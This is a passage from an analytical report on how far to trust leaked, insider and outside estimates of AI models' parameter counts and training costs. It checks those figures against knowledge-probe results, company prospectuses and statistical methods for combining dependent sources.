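(The constant of 0.242 follows from his published estimates.) A tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. Among mixture-of-experts models, the score correlates more closely with total parameters than with active ones, so the method usefully complements compute estimates, which give active parameters at best.

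To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. Half the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86 percent were within a factor of 3. The worst estimate, for a version of Llama 70B that Nvidia had trained further, was seven times too high. Li gives a 90 percent interval of a factor of 3.2 in either direction. These results understate the error a little, because he excluded open models that refused too many questions or whose later training had damaged their recall.

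Li also reports scores for several models that appear in MEDEC. The last column below converts those scores to sizes using his line.

| Model | MEDEC | Erdil | From Li's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion | 1.8 trillion (from the leaks) | 620 billion |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion | 200 billion | 390 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 billion | 400 billion | none |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 175 billion | none | 250 billion |
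| GPT-4o mini | 8 billion | none | 90 billion |

GPT-4's leaked size is 2.9 times the value from Li's line, just inside his interval. *CodeFusion* gives GPT-3.5 Turbo 20 billion parameters, which falls outside it. For that figure to be right, Li's method would have to be wrong by a factor of 12, more than it was for any of the 93 open models. MEDEC's figure of 8 billion for GPT-4o mini would require an error almost as large. A mixture-of-experts design could explain how GPT-3.5 Turbo might be narrow and still store so much information.

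The method is less reliable on closed models than on open ones, which weakens this evidence against the small figures. Developers train some models to refuse questions when unsure, and Li scores a refusal as a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6 percent of the questions correctly and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1 percent. On Li's line, these scores correspond to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Anthropic almost certainly didn't shrink the model more than 20-fold. On one of the harder levels, the newer model refused 85 percent of the questions and the older one 15 percent. Refusals lower the estimates, though, so they can't explain why those for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini are so high.

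The estimates also depend on the scoring rule. Li's first version, which spread widely in April 2026, deducted points for wrong answers and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran his code and found that it raised negative scores to zero on each level, contrary to the paper. Small models more often guess when they don't know the answer, so this raised their scores and flattened the line relating score to model size. As a result, the same high score corresponded to a much larger model. After removing this step and 131 questions they considered ambiguous or wrong, they got 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They presented this as a sign of how unstable the method was, not as their own estimate.

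Li replied that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days, without any review, and that for now the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". He listed results for other combinations of scoring rules and comparison models, which ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. His revised version no longer deducts points for wrong answers.

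| Model | Li, first version | Sturb and LawrenceC | Li, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 740 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion | 660 billion | 770 billion |
| Grok-4.20 | 540 billion | 770 billion | 690 billion |

A good fit to open models doesn't show which scoring rule is right. Li chose his original rule because it fitted them well. Sturb and LawrenceC found that a smaller penalty fitted the open models slightly better, but it gave sizes for the closed models that seemed too low to them. The problem is worst for the largest models, because Li had hardly any open models above a trillion parameters for comparison. Kimi K2.5, one of the few, has about 1 trillion. The first version's estimate for it was 3.1 trillion,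 and the corrected version's was 680 billion.

### Do the estimates match what Musk said about Grok?

Unlike most heads of AI companies, Elon Musk states the size of closed models outright. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that he told investors at a Baron Capital conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies 3 trillion for each of those.

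Li's revised version puts Grok-3 at 2.1 trillion parameters and Grok-4 at 2.0 trillion, about two-thirds of Musk's figure. The two sources appear to be independent, because Li fitted his line only to open models. But the test is loose. Li's interval for Grok-3 runs from 642 billion to 6.6 trillion, so almost any figure in that tenfold range would fit. A different scoring rule could also change the estimate. GPT-5 scores almost the same as Grok-3 in the revised version, and Sturb and LawrenceC's corrections put GPT-5 at 1.3 trillion, less than half of Musk's figure for Grok-3.

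Musk's claim that Grok-3 and Grok-4 are the same size has better support because their scores differ by only 0.2 percentage points. An error in the slope of Li's line would affect both estimates almost equally. The comparison could still mislead if xAI trained one model to refuse more often, as the two Claude Sonnet models show.

The estimate for Grok-4.20 is harder to interpret. Li's revised figure is a third of his estimate for Grok-4, which could mean that xAI built a smaller model or that the newer one answers more cautiously. In the first version, reasoning before answering raised Grok-4.20's estimated size from 110 billion to 540 billion parameters, but in the revised version it lowers the model's score.

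Musk was in a position to know the size of Grok-3 and Grok-4, and he could not have confused it with a competitor's plans, as Feldman may have done. His figure of 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5 is less trustworthy because he was describing an unfinished model to investors. He expected to release it in early 2026, but SpaceX was still training it in May, and xAI could have changed the design in the meantime. Outsiders could check his figures exactly if xAI released the weights, as it did for Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters.

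## What can company accounts confirm?

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026 ahead of a planned share sale, reports the company's total spending on computing but not how that spending was divided between training, research and serving customers. The total for 2024 was about $2.4 billion. The accounts are consistent with Amodei's remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which would be 1 to 4 percent of that total, but they don't confirm it. They are a better test of leaked totals. Most earlier press figures for Anthropic's compute and revenue were within 10 percent of the official ones.

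### Why does a filing count for more than a remark?

A chief executive faces few consequences for misremembering a number on stage, but investors can sue over a material misstatement in a prospectus. The US Securities Act of 1933 gives them this right once the registration statement containing the prospectus takes effect. Auditors also check the annual accounts, though usually not the half-year ones. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, Anthropic filed a confidential draft in June so that regulators could review its finances before the public saw them.

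Anthropic still blacked out the total of its future computing commitments in the public version of its filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Companies normally fill in such blanks later, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November, three weeks after the first public version.

The larger limitation is that accounting rules require companies to report spending by category, not by model. A computing bill covers everything the company did with its hardware, as does SpaceX's figure for the power its chips could draw.

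### What did Anthropic spend on computing?

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | $0.4 billion |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | $7.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $17.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | nearly $40 billion |

The figures for 2023 and the third quarter of 2026 come from a summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, which puts growth at a factor of 4 per year. The 2025 figure first appeared in a Reuters report on a draft prospectus. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which carries that report, calls that figure "a threefold surge from 2024", and dividing it by three gives the $2.4 billion for 2024. Because "threefold" is rounded, the true 2024 figure could be anywhere from about $2.1 billion to $2.9 billion.

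Anthropic reports the part of the bill that paid for answering customers' requests as cost of revenue, which was $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025 and $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers took at most 44 percent of compute in the earlier period and 27 percent in the later one. After allowing up to $640 million for free use of Claude, it attributes at least $5.93 billion of the 2026 bill to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

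The filing doesn't divide that remainder any further. Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it allocates the cost. Tom's Hardware's breakdown has no figure for any individual model, and no one can separate a training run from the experiments around it using these totals.

The compute bill also depends more on when chips are delivered than on when they are used. Anthropic records the expense as capacity becomes available, and it buys most of that capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $11.6 billion, or $2.08 for every dollar of compute, which implies a compute bill of about $5.6 billion. The bill rose to nearly $10 billion the next quarter. Large new rental contracts were starting at the time, so an outsider would probably be wrong to attribute the increase to one enormous training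 run.

### Does the 2024 bill support the remark about Sonnet?

Read most loosely, the remark could mean a cost of anywhere from $20 million to $90 million, or 0.8 to 3.7 percent of the 2024 bill. Amodei's comparison with DeepSeek implies a tighter limit of $48 million, or 2 percent. But a cost of $300 million would be only 12 percent of the bill, and even $1 billion would fit within it.

The 2023 bill sets a slightly tighter limit. If Anthropic had spent all $433 million on one run, at $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization on H100 chips, the run would have performed 3.1e26 FLOP. That is 19 times Epoch AI's imputed figure for Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024, so the limit is too high to rule out any plausible estimate for that model.

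Leaked monthly bills set a much tighter limit than the official annual totals. Zitron's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* lists what he says were Anthropic's payments to Amazon's cloud business for each month from January 2024 to September 2025. His anonymous sources had direct knowledge of the billing, and he says the figures are cash payments after discounts and credits.

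Going by Amodei's dates, Sonnet trained roughly between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic paid Amazon $60.9 million in February, $74.3 million in March and $101.1 million in April, a total of $236 million. If Sonnet trained on Amazon's machines, a $48 million run would have accounted for 20 percent of that total and a $90 million run for 38 percent, while a $300 million run would have exceeded it.

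The same bills set a ceiling on compute. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization, $236 million buys 1.7e26 FLOP, or 4.7 times Epoch AI's estimate for Sonnet. Anthropic could have exceeded that ceiling by training on Google's chips, since Amazon received only about 56 percent of the company's 2024 computing bill. The monthly figures therefore make it unlikely that Sonnet was very expensive to train, but they are consistent with a cost of either $30 million or $80 million.

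Company accounts also don't settle whether Anthropic had trained the larger Claude 3.5 Opus that SemiAnalysis described. The forum guess of $300 million for that model would have left $2.1 billion of the year's budget for everything else.

### Where did OpenAI's research compute go in 2024?

OpenAI has made no public filings, so Epoch AI's study of its 2024 spending starts from leaked totals. These come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists at The Information and The New York Times saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models) and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI warned that the documents were not completely reliable, partly because the figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections.

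Epoch AI had to guess what "multiple years" meant and assumed two. On that assumption, OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and charged half of it to that year. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company distinguished research compute from training compute, so Epoch AI added the full $2 billion to the $3 billion for training and got $5 billion for research and development. If OpenAI had spread the purchases over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

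Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models OpenAI released from about April 2024 to March 2025, a window that allows for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied its ranges for cluster size and training time by $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the others, it guessed a range of compute and converted it to dollars. For example, it guessed 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP for the video model Sora Turbo. It put the reasoning models at 1 to 30 percent of the compute of the models they were built on.

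The final runs came to about $480 million, or 9.6 percent of the $5 billion. Denain and Wu attribute the rest to research, which here includes any model OpenAI trained at full scale but never released.

GPT-4.5 dominates the result. The middle estimate of $370 million for its run is more than three-quarters of the total for all the models. Changing that one estimate moves the share a long way:

| Assumption about GPT-4.5 | Its final run | All final runs | Share of $5 billion |
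|---|---|---|---|
| Compute imputed from test scores | $90 million | $200 million | 4% |
| Middle of the hardware ranges | $370 million | $480 million | 9.6% |
| Top of every hardware range | $1.19 billion | $1.3 billion | 26% |

Even at the highest estimate of GPT-4.5's cost, about three-quarters of the money would have gone to other work. The finding that final runs took a minority of the spending is much more certain than the 10 percent figure.

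The leaked total also fits other information about OpenAI. The company had about $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024 and reportedly lost a lot of money, so it must have spent well over $4 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would leave it a margin of about 50 percent, which Epoch AI considered plausible. These figures support the overall scale of the leaked spending but not how it was divided between training and research.

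OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 have also leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, from reporting by Zitron that the Financial Times verified. The accounts cover a different year, so they can't be used to check the 2024 documents directly.

The Information reported that Anthropic spent $1.5 billion on servers for training in 2024. If final runs took a tenth of that, as at OpenAI, Anthropic would have spent $150 million on the final runs of all its released models, enough for three runs like Sonnet's at $48 million each. Amodei's figure of a few tens of millions of dollars for Sonnet is therefore consistent with a company computing bill of more than $2 billion. His figure is roughly the cost of repeating the run with a known recipe, and is of little use for estimating the cost of finding that recipe.

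The 10 percent is final runs' share of spending, and their share of operations is probably higher. Denain and Wu expect research to get fewer operations per dollar than a final run does, because experiments leave chips idle more often through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

### What do the Chinese prospectuses add?

MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) disclosed more about their compute use than Anthropic did, because they reported research and serving separately. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending lists the following figures, in millions of dollars.

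| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and development | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 38 | 9 |

Research compute was 45 percent of MiniMax's expenses and 59 percent of Z.ai's.

The video model Hailuo 02 is the largest of the MiniMax training runs that Denain and Wu estimated, and one of the least certain. It could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, because the company published too little about it. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the final runs' share of MiniMax's research compute from 22.6 to 12.2 percent. Denain and Wu consider 12.2 percent too low, because they couldn't remove the research that went into Hailuo from the total. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its reported spending covers only computing services from other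 companies and it also had some hardware of its own.

Denain and Wu put MiniMax's research compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's breakdown has $142 million for the last nine of those months. Both can be right only if the company spent almost nothing in the final quarter of 2024. If it spent at its average 2025 rate that quarter, the twelve-month total would be $189 million and the share spent on final training runs would fall to 17 percent. That would strengthen the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere. The discrepancy also shows that outsiders can misread even audited figures.

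These filings are only a loose check on compute estimates. The estimated cost of the final runs would have to be more than 4 times as high to exceed MiniMax's research spending, and 8 times as high to exceed Z.ai's.

### How accurate were the leaks about Anthropic's finances?

Anthropic's finances had been leaking for almost two years before it published them, so its prospectus offers a rare chance to check the leaks' accuracy. In the table, the official 2024 figures are calculated from growth rates that Reuters reported, and the 2025 figures for compute and total expenses come from the September draft.

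| Figure | Leaked or reported | Official | Reported ÷ official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | $2.5 billion | about $2.4 billion | 1.0 |
| Compute, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 0.93 |
| Revenue, 2024 | $400 million to $600 million | about $380 million | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | about $1.15 billion | $1.163 billion | 0.99 |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | nearly $4.6 billion | 0.98 |
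| Total expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 0.77 |

Both compute figures came from The Information, and Epoch AI used them in its model of Anthropic's chips. Epoch AI allowed for an error of 20 percent in either direction, and both official figures fall within that range. The 2025 figure of $6.8 billion may not be a separate leak, though. The Information had also reported $4.1 billion for training models that year and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after serving costs) of 40 percent. On revenue of $4.5 billion, that margin implies $2.7 billion for serving, and adding the training cost gives exactly $6.8 billion.

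The reported margin of 40 percent for 2025 looks plausible beside the official half-year accounts. These show a margin of only 12 percent for the first half of 2025, so Anthropic would have needed about 50 percent in the second half. By the first half of 2026, its margin had reached 85 percent.

Press reports were especially accurate on half-year revenue. Zitron had collected reports of Anthropic's annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) and converted them back to monthly figures, estimating April himself from the growth rate. His figures for January to June add up to between $1.14 billion and $1.15 billion, which is within 2 percent of the accounts. They were this close even though the reports came from several outlets and companies have an incentive to base annualized figures on their best week.

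The worst score probably reflects a difference in definition. Epoch AI added $4.5 billion in revenue to a projected loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. That measure of loss excludes some costs counted in the official operating expenses, and companies often exclude shares given to staff too. Compute accounts for only about $0.5 billion of the $3 billion gap. Epoch AI called its figures for Anthropic "somewhat speculative" for this kind of reason.

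The accounts also explain most of another leaked number that had looked alarming. The Information reported that Anthropic used up $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, more than half of it on a one-off payment for access to data centers. Zitron assumed revenue of $600 million, which put total spending at $6.2 billion. After subtracting the Amazon bills, he couldn't account for $4.85 billion. The official compute figure implies that about $1.1 billion of this went to other suppliers. The one-off payment was at least $2.8 billion, and an advance payment becomes an expense only as the company receives the computing it paid for. The remaining $1 billion or so is a reasonable amount for staff and everything else at a company with 915 employees and some other large costs.

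### Did the draft prospectus match the final one?

Reports on the draft were accurate where the public filing allows a comparison, which is to be expected because the reporters were reading an earlier copy of the same document. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) puts a 2025 accounting charge at roughly $34 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, which draws on the public version, puts it at $34.3 billion. The charge reflects the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares, and Anthropic spent none of it on computing. The company's $42 billion net loss for 2025 is therefore a very poor guide to its training costs.

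The commitments to cloud companies changed more. The newsletter thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on a later draft, which listed $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft. The public filing lists at least $114.5 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. The draft's Microsoft figure is 69 percent of the final one, most likely because Anthropic signed for more capacity in between.

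A much bigger error appeared when news sites passed the story on. The Korea Times' version of the Reuters report says Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing "in coming year". Business Standard's version says "in coming years", and IBTimes UK gives the period as a decade. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so it could hardly have planned to spend more than a hundred times that in a single year. The reporters had the amount right, but readers of the Korea Times' version would have overestimated annual spending about tenfold.

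### Were outside estimates of the compute bill close?

Zitron's figures for Anthropic's Amazon bills are lower than the company's total compute spending, as they must be if they are right. He lists $1.44 billion for the first half of 2025, or 62 percent of the $2.33 billion that Anthropic later reported for all its compute. His guess that Anthropic probably paid Google about as much as Amazon in 2024 fits less well, because it implies a total of $2.7 billion, 11 percent above the official figure. Applied to the first half of 2025, the same guess gives $2.88 billion, which is 24 percent too high.

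In September 2026, before the public filing, Epoch AI used two leaked annual totals to estimate how fast Anthropic was spending at the end of 2024. It put the rate at $3.58 billion per year, with a 90 percent interval from $2.73 billion to $4.47 billion. A smooth curve through the official figures for 2024 and the first half of 2025 gives a rate of about $3.7 billion per year at the same point. The estimate was within 5 percent of that, but it relied on leaks of the same accounts, so the comparison mainly tests Epoch AI's assumption about how spending grew within the year.

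Epoch AI had been less sure about 2025. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was 42 percent of OpenAI's, yet OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of the year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. One of Epoch AI's explanations was that Anthropic had added most of its capacity late in the year. The accounts support this, since $5.0 billion of the $7.33 billion fell in the second half. But OpenAI's spending was also growing quickly, so late growth at Anthropic can explain only part of the difference. Cheaper chips from Google and Amazon could explain some of the rest, but Anthropic's filing doesn't break down its computing by type of chip.

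## How much weight should an insider figure get?

Most press figures for Anthropic's computing and revenue were within 10 percent of the company's accounts. Elon Musk claimed one gigawatt for Colossus 2, about four times what Epoch AI thinks was running there at the time. Readers usually have to decide how far to trust such figures before any accounts or satellite images appear.

When someone with access to the run gives a figure for a clearly defined quantity, it deserves about as much weight as a good outside estimate. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, combining Amodei's remark about cost with Epoch AI's estimate from test scores gives about 2.6e25 FLOP, with a 90 percent range that extends a factor of 2.9 either way. The remark alone gives a wider range, a factor of about 4 either way. But if outsiders calculated their estimate from the insider figure, combining the two adds no information.

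### What should a reader check?

The most basic check is whether the speaker had access to the number. Altman and Amodei could look up what their own models cost. Andrew Feldman, who put GPT-4 at 100 trillion parameters, was repeating what he had heard from another company. The Microsoft researchers who published sizes for OpenAI's models took them from public articles. A figure from someone without access is an outside estimate, and often a poor one.

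Even an accurate figure can mislead readers who don't know what it counts. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, an earlier draft of SpaceX's prospectus gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2. The article compared this with the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing, and concluded that SpaceX would recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month.

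The two clusters have about 430 megawatts of compute power, so the draft's figure comes to $1.16 billion. Epoch AI estimates their capital cost at $18.6 billion, 16 times as much. Both can be right if the draft left out the chips. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the amended prospectus, supports this reading because it refers to "data center construction costs" when it compares Colossus 2 with the industry. Recovering $18.6 billion would take about 15 months of Anthropic's payments, even before running costs.

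The weight an insider figure deserves also depends on what the speaker gains if people believe it, whether anyone could check it later, and what penalty the speaker would face if it were false. Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters. In the amended prospectus, where a false statement could lead to a lawsuit, SpaceX says only that it expects its next models to "scale toward multiple trillions of parameters". The legal risk makes the prospectus statement more trustworthy, but it also made SpaceX less specific.

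The last check is whether the insider figure and the outside estimate come from the same source. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails this check because Epoch AI started from Anthropic's comment about the cost.

### Which way does each motive push?

| Speaker | Likely bias | Evidence of that bias |
|---|---|---|
| Executive arguing about a rival's costs (Amodei on Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | too low | none |
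| Newsletter selling reports (SemiAnalysis) | too detailed and too certain, in either direction | mixed |
| Founder advertising a cluster (Musk on Colossus 2) | too high | clear in one case |
| Company selling shares (SpaceX, Anthropic) | favourable wording and omissions | some |

Amodei wanted DeepSeek's low costs to look unremarkable, so he had a reason to make Sonnet sound cheap. His remark implies about 2e25 FLOP of compute, which is indeed lower than the 3.6e25 that Epoch AI inferred from test scores, but only by a factor of 1.8. Given the uncertainty in both estimates, they would typically differ by a factor of 3.7 even if neither were biased.

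The direction of the bias also depends on why the figure was given. In a 2023 pitch deck, written to raise money, Anthropic put the cost of its next model at a billion dollars.

SemiAnalysis needs subscribers, and surprising, detailed claims attract them. Still, its estimate for Colossus 2 was close to the numbers SpaceX later published. SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at the site on 22 August 2025 and calculated that they could cool roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Nine months later, SpaceX put the first cluster at approximately 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts. Musk had also posted about the site, so SemiAnalysis may not have relied on the chillers alone.

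That success is weak evidence for SemiAnalysis's claims from unnamed sources, because it came from counting chillers, which anyone with a good enough image can do. No one has confirmed its GPT-4 figures, and Amodei contradicted its account of how Anthropic trained Sonnet.

Musk's gigawatt claim was too high, as one would expect from someone promoting a cluster. But Epoch AI estimates that the site had 946 megawatts five months later, and Anthropic's announcement supported Musk's chip count for Colossus 1. His claims about what is already running therefore deserve less weight than his counts of installed chips, but one exaggerated claim doesn't justify dividing all his figures by four.

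A company selling shares can legally mislead investors by choosing what to leave out. SpaceX removed the $2.7 million figure but kept its claim that its construction costs are "considerably lower than industry benchmarks", which nobody can check without a number. It isn't clear why SpaceX removed a favorable figure, which Morningstar describes as roughly a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark. SpaceX may have had trouble substantiating it, or may not have wanted customers to see how little the buildings cost.

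### How often are anonymous reports right?

No one seems to have checked the accuracy of a large set of leaks about training runs, but economists have done so for merger rumors. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura (2015) studied which features of a newspaper report predict whether the rumor comes true. They traced 501 rumors from 2000 to 2011 back to the first article and checked whether anyone made a public bid for the company within a year. Unnamed sources were behind 92 percent of the rumors. Only 33 percent of the rumors came true, and 15 percent correctly named the bidder.

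The 33 percent figure for merger rumors isn't a good estimate of how often compute leaks are right. A merger rumor is partly a forecast, so a report of real negotiations counts as wrong if the talks collapse before a bid, whereas a leak about a finished training run describes something that has already happened. But newspapers have more reason to be careful about mergers, because readers can see within a year whether a bid arrived, while GPT-4's token count may never become public.

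Ahern and Sosyura found that merger rumors were more likely to come true when the article gave a specific price, discussed possible bidders or described advanced negotiations. Articles with more words such as "maybe" and "appears" were less accurate. Articles were more accurate when the journalist was older, had a journalism degree or specialized in the company's industry.

By these standards, the detailed GPT-4 thread looks better than a vague remark. But a precise number in a compute leak may have been calculated by multiplying other numbers, as the thread's 2.15e25 FLOP probably was. The thread's engineering details are better evidence of access than that figure.

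Ahern and Sosyura found that rumors about large companies with famous brands were less likely to come true, and suggest that newspapers accept weaker stories when more people will read them. OpenAI has been the most famous AI developer since it released ChatGPT, so leaks about it may need more caution than leaks about, say, MiniMax.

Readers also trust the average rumor too much. The target's share price rose 4.3 percent more than the market on the day of the report, then lost 1.4 points of that gain over the next ten days.

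### How to combine a figure with an estimate

Errors in compute estimates are ratios, so the calculation works best on a logarithmic scale, where an estimate of double the true value and an estimate of half of it are equally far off. Each number also needs a standard deviation, which measures how far the number is likely to be from the truth.

Epoch AI reports that its test-score method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or 0.34 in log10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average error is about 0.8 of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation is 0.43. The plausible range for the cost remark is about 5e24 to 8e25 FLOP, with a midpoint of 2e25 on a logarithmic scale. If that range has a 90 percent chance of containing the truth, the standard deviation is 0.37 in log10.

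The standard method weights each number by 1 ÷ (standard deviation)², so that the more precise one counts for more.

| | FLOP | log10 | Standard deviation | Weight | 90% range, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From test scores | 3.6e25 | 25.56 | 0.43 | 5.4 | factor of 5.1 |
| From the cost remark | 2.0e25 | 25.30 | 0.37 | 7.3 | factor of 4.1 |
| Combined | 2.6e25 | 25.41 | 0.28 | 12.7 | factor of 2.9 |

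The combined logarithm is the weighted average, (5.4 × 25.56 + 7.3 × 25.30) ÷ 12.7 = 25.41. The combined standard deviation is 1 ÷ √12.7 = 0.28, so the 90 percent range is 8.9e24 to 7.4e25 FLOP.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact inputs. The standard deviation for the test-score method is 0.36, not 0.43, when calculated directly from the seven published test cases. Using that value gives 2.7e25 FLOP and a factor of 2.7. The seven estimates were also too high by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Correcting for that lowers the combined figure to 2.2e25 FLOP, although seven cases are too few to establish a bias.

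Doubts about a speaker should be reflected in a larger standard deviation. If a reader distrusts Amodei's motive or wording enough to double the standard deviation to 0.74, the remark's share of the total weight falls from 57 to 25 percent. The combined figure rises to 3.1e25 FLOP, with a range of a factor of 4.1. Shifting the figure itself to correct for bias would require knowing the size of the bias, which can't be estimated from a single past case.

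An insider figure should be averaged with an outside estimate only when both measure the same thing. Musk said Colossus 2 had already reached a gigawatt, but that figure corresponds to the 550,000 chips xAI planned to install, whereas Epoch AI's 239 megawatts was an estimate of what was running that day. The geometric mean of the two is 489 megawatts, about twice what was probably running.

### What if both come from the same source?

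The calculation above assumes that the two errors are independent. Suppose instead that Epoch AI had calculated its estimate of 3.6e25 FLOP from Amodei's remark, adding assumptions about prices and utilization. Any error in the remark would then be in the estimate too, along with new errors from the assumptions. The estimate would contain no information about Sonnet that wasn't already in the remark, so its best weight would be zero.

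Partial dependence falls between these cases. Statisticians measure it by the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together.

| Relationship | Correlation of errors | Best combined figure (FLOP) | 90% range, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 2.6e25 | factor of 2.9 |
| Partly dependent | 0.5 | 2.5e25 | factor of 3.6 |
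| Estimate calculated from the remark | 0.86 | 2.0e25 | factor of 4.1 |

The 0.86 is the ratio of the two standard deviations, 0.37 ÷ 0.43. A reader who averaged the two estimates without noticing the dependence would report a 90 percent range of a factor of 2.9, which would contain the true value only about 77 percent of the time.

The problem gets worse as more sources join in. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. For k equally precise sources whose errors all have the same correlation r with each other, the equivalent number is

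k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If sources have a correlation of 0.5, five of them are worth 1.7 independent sources, and adding more can never raise the total above 2. With a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 1.25. Ten articles that repeat the SemiAnalysis figures for GPT-4 count as one source.

Experts often agree closely enough for this to matter. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists correlations between judges of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling, and suggests that consulting many experts often isn't worth it. These figures don't directly measure shared errors, because experts' opinions can also be highly correlated when they are all correct.

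Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, analysed how to pool opinions that are dependent because the experts share information. Sources of AI leaks usually share information too, but outsiders rarely know how much. A cautious reader can then use only the more precise of two sources' numbers, since its range doesn't depend on the correlation between them. For Sonnet, that means keeping the factor of 4.1, although combining the numbers might narrow it to 2.9.

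### Which figures survive?

The insider figures that reach a reader are a biased sample. Some spread because they are surprising, such as the claims that GPT-4 had 100 trillion parameters and that ChatGPT had 20 billion, both of which came from people without direct knowledge. Others spread because they fit what people already believe, which makes leaks and estimates appear to agree more than they do.

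Suppose ten people each invent a compute figure at random from a hundredfold range centred on the published estimate, with every point on the logarithmic scale equally likely. There is a 69 percent chance that at least one figure will be within 25 percent of the estimate. If people repeat that one and forget the others, a later reader will see an impressive match between a leak and an outside estimate, even though the leaked figure was made up.

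Wrong figures also last because companies rarely correct them. In Ahern and Sosyura's sample, the target declined to comment on 46 percent of the rumors, and for another 38 percent the article didn't mention any attempt to contact it. When an AI developer does correct a figure, it may be because the error was inconvenient. Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick about a compute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that was too high, but outsiders can't know whether it would have corrected one that was too low.

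Repetition can also change who appears to have made a claim. Tom's Hardware used a satellite image from Epoch AI to dispute Musk's claim of one gigawatt. Yet Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* cites Epoch AI's analysts as saying that xAI was the first company to pass one gigawatt of computing power for AI training. A reader who saw Musk's announcement and then this article would think an independent group had confirmed his claim.

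### Which uses can tolerate the error?

The best argument for using insider figures is that nothing better exists for most closed models. Ignoring Amodei's remark would leave only the test-score estimate for Sonnet, with its factor of 5.1.

Long trends can still be measured despite errors of this size. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold error in GPT-4's figure would be only about 6 percent of the rise in training compute since AlexNet.

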